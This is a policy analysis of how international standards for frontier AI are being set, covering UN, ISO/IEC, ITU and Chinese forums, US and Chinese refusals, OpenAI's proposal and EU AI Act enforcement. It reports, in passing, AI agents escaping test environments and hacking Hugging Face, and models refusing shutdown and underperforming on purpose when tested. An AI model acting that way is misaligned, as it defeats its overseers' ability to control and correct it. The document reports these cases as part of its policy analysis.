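No body has yet issued a standard for frontier AI that developers in both the United States and China follow. Governments have therefore had little to reject in the way the EU rejected the Codex hormone limits. They have mostly rejected declarations, appointments and the idea that an international body should write such standards.

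### The forums that exist

Six forums have some claim to the work, although only some of them write standards.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | What it produces | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | Ballots, with a two-thirds threshold | Standards on terms, risk and management | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites them |
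| ITU | 194 states, plus companies | Normally consensus | Technical recommendations | Voluntary |
| Network of AI institutes | Institutes from about ten governments, including the United States but not China | Informal agreement | Joint tests and shared methods | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts agree on their own reports | Assessments of the evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion | A summary by the chairs | None |
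| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states, by one count | Member governments decide | No standards yet | Could bind its members at most |

The ISO/IEC committee (Joint Technical Committee 1, Subcommittee 42) is the most conventional of these. The American National Standards Institute, a private association, runs its secretariat, and Chinese experts are active in it. Companies also take part. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the committee among the standards groups the company has joined.

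The best-known AI standard from ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records, and an outside auditor can then certify it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025, so the standard has some authority among frontier developers. But it does not limit the capabilities of a certified company's models.

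The ITU has come closer to testing the models themselves. In 2025 it approved a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many jobs. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. The recommendation does not yet provide a common test, because two laboratories could follow its general criteria and still give a model different tasks. It also attaches no consequences to the scores. The leading American developers rarely, if ever, cite it when they publish results.

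Under the ITU's fast procedure for technical recommendations, it takes two objecting states to block approval at the final meeting.

The network of AI institutes does the most practical work on frontier models. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. In one, they measured how much the language of a question changes a model's answers. The network has no treaty or votes, and no government has to use its methods.

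The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, six months after the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, and the other members gave up very little by accepting it.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes suit standards work because they combine technical expertise with a government's power to bring people together. It compares three groups the institutes could work through: the signatories of a 2024 declaration in Seoul, a group built around the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. The paper treats these as alternatives, but governments have since started versions of all three.

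In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes them as an attempt at more inclusive governance. The panel does for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. In September 2026 it published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

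The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, shortly after the panel's first report. Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, published *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). It proposed that the first two sessions produce six things, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a mechanism to make national regulations work together. It also warned against two days of scripted national statements. The proposals show that some people want the Dialogue to prepare standards, but it has no power to adopt them.

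China's organisation is the newest. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026). Nemko sells AI compliance services and is not an official source, so the number is provisional. The signatories may also not be members yet, because states normally have to ratify a treaty before it binds them. The organisation's stated aims include global governance standards for AI, so it could become a rival to the other forums, but no one can choose between them until it issues standards.

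### What the United States and China refused

The first clear American refusal of this period came at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when the United States did not sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, signed. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian governments. His speech is the best guide to the American reasons, though it was about regulation in general, not the text of the statement.

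The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for nearly opposite reasons. The United States feared too many rules, while the UK government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

A year later, in February 2026, the United States tried to block appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as it had blocked appointments at the WTO. It had let the General Assembly create the panel without a vote, but when the Assembly came to appoint the 40 members, the United States called for a vote and lost by 117 to two. Only Paraguay sided with it, while China voted for the appointments and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

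The panel got all its members, with near-unanimous support, despite the American objection, because the General Assembly, unlike the WTO's dispute committee, can appoint people by majority vote.

Also in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, and neither published a detailed explanation. Of the 85 countries there, 35 signed, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration's 20 principles covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because each wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict itself more than its adversaries did. Standards that require restraint face this problem, which may explain why the two rivals both declined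 despite disagreeing about the UN.

American participation in these summits on military AI had also declined. The United States and China both endorsed the call from the first summit in 2023, but of the two, only the United States endorsed its successor in 2024.

The United States and China set out their broader positions in the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France convened the meeting the same week that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 national statements to the General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The centre describes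 China as taking the opposite position in response.

Kratsios was repeating established policy in slightly milder words. In the same chamber a year earlier, he had said that the United States totally rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. By 2026 he distinguished dialogue, which the United States would join, from governance, which it would not. Trump used stronger language in Shenzhen that November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

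China says that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups or divide along ideological lines. It has supported the UN bodies in line with that position. But this support has committed China to little so far, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose requirements on Chinese developers. China's vote for the panel shows which forum it prefers, but it is little evidence of whether China would follow a demanding standard from that forum.

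Either of the two could also veto a binding measure on frontier AI in the Security Council.

### The call for an international body

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal with three requests. The full text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

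1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Countries in all regions should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

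The third request would give one body more of the work than any existing forum has. The most demanding part is verification, which means checking whether a developer or government has done what it claims. But the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" an institution, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they did not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a compulsory testing scheme. They also asked companies for mandatory testing, but a legislature would have to require it, because companies cannot bind their competitors.

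News reports disagree about how many countries signed.

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Finnish president's office | 22 leaders from 20 countries |
| Pajhwok Afghan News | 20 countries and the EU |
| The Next Web | 21 countries and the European Commission |
| The Hague Insider | 21 countries |
| DCNews | 22 states |

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch. The list of signatories has 22 names because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) both correctly give 20 countries. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21, probably because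 it counts Finland twice. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) probably reaches 21 either the same way or by counting the Commission as a country.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had not signed. This is weaker evidence of refusal than a vote against, since a government may not have had time to decide, and the call remained open to new signatories.

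Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of a Politico story, takes this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because they are smaller and more focused.

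The nuclear comparison helps explain the ambition but leaves open what AI inspectors would count. IAEA inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are physical and hard to make. A trained model is a set of files that a developer can copy, so inspectors would need to count something else, such as computing equipment or records of training runs.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, raises a different objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*: negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. A government can prosecute under its own laws while it negotiates, but his point about time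 is harder to answer because new generations of models arrive so quickly.

### OpenAI's proposal for American leadership

OpenAI published its own plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the same day, 21 September. OpenAI wants the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, including standards for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. The company said that fully autonomous RSI was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

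Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes how it would work. Standard-setting would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, and would build on the institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The standards could cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards RSI, including how much research inside a company is autonomous
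- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI said each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. The standards would not be licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. The company compared this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep national authority.

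The aviation comparison only partly fits. International aviation standards leave authority with national regulators, but those regulators must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers. The common standards are useful largely because they let one country trust another's certificate. Under OpenAI's proposal, a country could use the standards in the same way, but the company was not asking any country to do so.

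Much of the proposal consists of coordination standards. But a trigger for human review is closer to a restraint standard, because a company that pauses its automated research so that a person can check it will fall behind one that does not.

OpenAI argued for American leadership mainly because different national rules could fragment evaluations and reporting, and because the United States is at the front of AI development and has influence over global networks in finance, trade, defence and technology. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*, the company also argued that failing to lead could weaken the existing networks of the United States and its allies. These are good reasons for Washington to take part, but they are less likely to persuade Beijing, which would be adopting standards organised by a rival's government agency.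 China was not among the countries whose institutes OpenAI named.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. Its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and technical standards without licences would burden it less than compulsory approval. But it has promised to support the most demanding kind of restraint standard. In a separate policy statement, it said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back its own models.

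OpenAI's design fits the American position better than Stubb and Støre's does. A government that rejects "global governance" could still lead a group that writes voluntary test methods, since it would keep control of its own laws. Both proposals include common evaluations and shared incident reports. They differ on mandatory testing before release, which the 22 leaders requested and OpenAI's standards would not impose, and on whether an international institution should verify anything.

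### Nine governments and nine companies in Paris

France, which had not signed the September call, hosted another declaration on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had signed the call in September. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, but nine companies did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

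The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods. They named cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as priorities. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarking tools.

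The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They made a more qualified promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already allows such evaluation on its own terms may not have to change anything.

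American companies therefore signed a text that their government had not. The same pattern appeared in meat and accounting, where firms followed the rules that mattered to their customers abroad. This is still early evidence, however. The declaration has no penalty for breaking it, and several of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. Whether the signatories publish results in the common format once it exists will be better evidence.

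The declaration also gives the network of AI institutes a role in making test results more comparable between regions. Because the United States belongs to the network, its officials may work on methods for a declaration their government did not join.

Some of the same governments are making smaller arrangements. Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and the United Kingdom issued a non-binding statement of intent for Norway's national AI hub to work with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models, and for the two governments to coordinate more closely on international standards (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that they plan a fuller memorandum later.

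### The US-China channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China have kept most of their cooperation with each other on AI outside all these forums. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

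The US-China channel is meant for warning each other about serious AI incidents before a misunderstanding turns into a security crisis. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but it was still not operating by mid-November, and senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly, according to VOA (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use their talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to give such warnings. He also said they would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, which would extend the channel to standards work.

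Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, the most specific result reported from the meeting. He said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

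The Chinese account was more general, promising greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That broadly supports Bessent's account but not the specific military commitment.

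BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the larger claim that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. It does not explain what the guardrails would be, and neither Bessent nor Xinhua is reported to have described such an agreement. Until one of the governments confirms it, it is safer to conclude that the Shenzhen meeting produced an oral understanding on military use and a promise of further talks.

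That understanding would still go further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a principle that covers major military operations of any kind.

It also resembles part of the A Coruña declaration, which both countries had declined nine months earlier. They may object less to the principle than to accepting it in a forum that others run. Or they may have found an unwritten promise easier to make because nobody can hold them to specific wording. An outside government can't tell which explanation is right, since there is no text to cite, no common test and no body to ask for an interpretation.

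Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. That may be true of a rule about human involvement, which requires little computing power. Competition seems more likely to affect shared test methods, because a country that reveals how it tests its models may also reveal what they can do.

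### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to make technology supply chains more secure.

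The declaration concerns the supply of AI technology and the infrastructure behind it. VOA reports that the signatories will cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including goods, software, materials and knowledge, where this could threaten national security. It also reports that they will protect critical infrastructure, meaning the ports, transport, energy, communications and computer networks that the supply chains need. The reported framework includes no method for testing models and no capability threshold.

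Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said that it did not mean to isolate any one country. The declaration could still influence standards indirectly. As in the two-bloc example, if Chinese developers expect to lose access to American technology and allied markets anyway, China has less reason to accept tests the signatories write.

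### Fragmentation or a division of labour

The United States and China have both endorsed at least one recent text on AI. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 90 countries and international organisations supported a declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration sets out seven broad areas for cooperation but does not commit anyone to a particular test or limit.

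| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted for |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Stubb and Støre's call, September 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Absent | Absent |
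| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Led | Outside the group |

Frontier AI has never had an accepted standard, so the current situation is not fragmentation in the stricter sense, in which several standards or forums replace one accepted one and do not recognise one another. Most of the groups also do different things. The UN panel assesses evidence, the US-China channel is for emergencies, and the San Francisco Declaration is about chips, ports and smuggling. The situation still looks like fragmentation, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) draws a similar conclusion in its title from that summer's meetings of the G7, the UN and the ITU.

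The groups also share members. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris and San Francisco declarations within a week of each other. So five of the nine American partners have also joined one of the two efforts the United States stayed out of, and evidently do not see the groups as opposing camps.

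Some of the forums also cooperate directly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists standards events that the ITU held or planned with ISO and the IEC in New Delhi, Geneva and Seoul. The Paris signatories referred to both the network of institutes and the September call. The Center on International Cooperation sees three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow US-China arrangement and the UN. It suggests that they might eventually converge at the UN.

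Nobody planned this division of labour. Governments chose forums that suited their politics, and some of the work is assigned to no one. No forum can verify what a developer reports, and none has set a capability threshold that triggers a duty across borders. The September call is an attempt to assign that work, but the two governments with the most to verify have not supported it.

A real split could develop over test methods, because too many groups want to write them. The institutes already do, the ITU has its recommendation, and the Paris signatories have promised a common framework. OpenAI wants CAISI to organise the work, while American and Chinese officials have discussed sharing methods of their own. China's new organisation could add another set. These efforts may converge, since developers would rather test a model once. They could also produce two sets of tests, as happened with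 crash-test dummies, with American allies recognising one and China's partners the other.

Mutual recognition of test results is the evidence to watch for. Several forums can coexist without much harm if institutes in London or Singapore accept a Chinese laboratory's results and Chinese laboratories accept theirs. Whatever the declarations promise, the split will have begun if each side starts to require its own test for government contracts or market access.

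Frontier AI standard-setting is currently closer to an unplanned division of labour than to fragmentation, with test methods as the main exception. The ISO/IEC committee and the ITU are the only forums where American and Chinese experts write technical standards together under settled rules. They would be the natural places to keep test methods from diverging, but governments have so far taken their newest and most urgent proposals elsewhere.

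## Whether frontier AI standards can work without the United States or China

The case for pessimism about frontier AI standards has four premises.

1. A safety standard works only if the developers at the frontier follow it.
2. Nearly all of those developers are in the United States or China.
3. A government that rejects the standard will not impose it.
4. Developers will not follow it unless a government makes them.

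An AI company in San Francisco must follow California law as well as US federal law, and EU law if it sells in the EU. A refusal in Washington or Beijing would therefore make a standard useless for that country's developers only if no other government could regulate them.

### Which standards need every developer

A limit on training, the clearest kind of restraint standard, fails if even one leading developer ignores it, but a test method can work without a developer's consent. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so an institute in London can test them without asking. American developers keep most of their best models closed. Outsiders can test those through the ordinary paid service, but only with the safeguards switched on, and the developer can cut off their access.

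Victims can also report incidents and describe the damage, but usually only the developer can find out which model caused it and why. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that Brussels had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

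### Where the leading models are made

Frontier AI development is largely concentrated in the United States and China. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes American companies pursuing the frontier with the most advanced chips, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, open models. Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer elsewhere. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the European Commission has sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. Probably only a handful of them work at the frontier.

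Open weights let people outside the country where a model was made control their own copies of it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025, using different measures. ISO and the IEC allow 36 months to develop a standard. If the lag stays in that range, a downloadable model could gain a dangerous ability that a closed model has today before a committee finishes writing the test for it.

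European companies increasingly run Chinese models on their own machines. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes this partly to price and partly to fear of losing access to American models. It mentions that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. A European regulator can hold Siemens to a standard even if Alibaba ignores it. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, and Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power.

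### What a refusal in Washington leaves in place

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

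International standards can reach American developers directly through the Californian law, which requires a company's published framework to explain how the company takes account of national and international standards. This is much weaker than a duty to comply, because a company could say that it makes little use of them, but it would have to say so publicly. A state can also copy an international text into its own law, although it has no vote in the body that wrote it.

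The federal government can try to stop states from adopting AI standards it has rejected. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws by statute. States also have less freedom to act in foreign affairs than in domestic matters. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions policy. A state that adopted a standard because the president had rejected it might face a similar challenge, though a law about safety within the state would be easier to defend.

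A government that rejects international AI standards may still encourage many of the same practices at home. In September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls over their models. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors will need criteria for their checks. They could use an international test method without Washington's endorsement, but they could also use one that the companies write themselves.

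### What China recommends and what it requires

China's most detailed text on frontier risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. It describes models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for countries to align their technical standards and names China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for cooperation.

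American and European researchers worry about the same behaviour, so Chinese experts would have little technical reason to reject a test for it. But the framework is guidance under which developers should check safety during training, and outside evaluators have no right to see the work, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

Chinese guidance can become more binding over time. When TC260 published the first version of its guidance in 2024, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected new national standards to adopt its basic elements. TC260's two guides on AI agents, one published in July 2026 and the other in draft that September, are still not mandatory.

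The binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch, and officials can inspect their training data and algorithms. Zhao sees a gap in the rules, because a developer that only publishes its model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public. The rules could therefore apply least to open-weight models, which spread most easily abroad.

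China could reject an international standard and still require something similar of its own public services, or praise the standard and require nothing. Its registration rules are therefore a better guide to what developers in China will do than its position at the UN.

### The European route to American developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

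The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the 2025 Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign, as Kroet (2025) noted when 26 companies became the first signatories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported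 that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

| Developers | Response to the Code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed all three chapters |
| Mistral (France) | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other large Chinese developers | Not on the European Commission's list |

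Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI supported the safety chapter but will have to show by other means that it meets the Act's remaining duties. Whether a company refuses also depends on the subject. Meta and about 190 other organisations later signed a different EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu found that Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned company among them.

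Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Five large American companies signed anyway, which is good evidence that a government's opposition does not stop its developers from accepting a foreign rule, at least when the government only complains.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI says its safety work matches the Code. This is weak evidence that developers changed their conduct, because a company could show such a match without changing anything. The Code is also European, so developers' response to it is evidence of whether they accept foreign rules, but not of whether they accept rules from an international body.

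An international standard could still take effect through the Act. The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until European standards bodies publish standards on the subject, and developers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply. The European bodies often adopt ISO and IEC texts. If they adopted a test method that ISO had approved over American or Chinese objections, using it could become the easiest way for an American company to comply with European law.

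### Enforcement so far

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sent its first formal requests for information, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes as the first use of the new powers. Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU, found the requests demanding. He says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way. Virkkunen said the questions covered the use of outside experts to test models and how companies monitor models after release.

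On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Both companies had already reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

The European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That seems very few to check the work of companies whose agents have surprised their own engineers.

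### Compliance in exchange for legal protection

Developers may also follow a standard because it protects them in court. Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to take part. Certification would shield a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by being more lenient.

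Ball's scheme still needs government, because it requires a statute. But liability for such harm is mostly governed by state law in the United States, so a state could in principle offer the exchange if Congress did not. An international body would then have to persuade only the certifiers to use its test method. How much developers value the protection from liability depends on how much they fear being sued, and they would gain little from it if courts rarely hold them responsible for misuse.

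### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more forceful method in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would work in four steps.

1. An international organisation sets minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers.
2. It audits each country's laws and enforcement, and certifies the countries that meet the standards.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones.
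4. Certified countries also stop exporting key inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified ones.

The organisation could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that countries outside it would lose more trade each time a new member joined. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and a country can keep out airlines whose home regulator is too weak. Each government would still supervise its own AI companies, so international inspectors would not have to enter private laboratories.

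This could work well against a small country that hoped to attract developers with loose rules. The United States would be much harder to pressure. American AI tools already help companies around the world write software and design products, so a strict ban would cover a large share of what certified countries buy. Those countries would probably weaken the ban before the United States changed its law.

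American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips, so the threat of losing them has less force. The organisation could instead offer China the chips it cannot buy now in return for certification, which would give it a real incentive to take part. But the organisation could not promise those chips without the United States, because American companies design most of them and American law controls where they go.

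### When a developer or its government can hit back

A developer can avoid a foreign rule by withholding its model from the market where the rule applies. Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their services in China, so the Chinese government can't use its rules on AI services offered to the public to influence them.

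Withholding a model from a market makes financial sense when complying with the market's standards would cost more than the profit at stake. Take a hypothetical developer that makes €2 billion a year in profit on €4 billion of EU revenue. It would pay €50 million for extra tests to stay in the EU. But if a standard delayed its models everywhere, at a cost of €3 billion, the developer would do better to leave or to sell Europeans an older model.

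Much therefore depends on whether a company can comply in one place only. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect", and argues that it happens when a company finds it impractical to make a separate version for Europe. A developer can easily filter a model's answers only for European users. But it trains the model once, so it either meets a training requirement everywhere or not at all. Such a requirement therefore has a wider reach, but the developer also has more reason to refuse it.

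Governments can retaliate as well. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The United States can also cut off supply. In June 2026, its export controls briefly took Fable 5, one of Anthropic's best models, offline worldwide, according to Huxiu. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of AI companies that such cutoffs would hurt European customers and the companies themselves.

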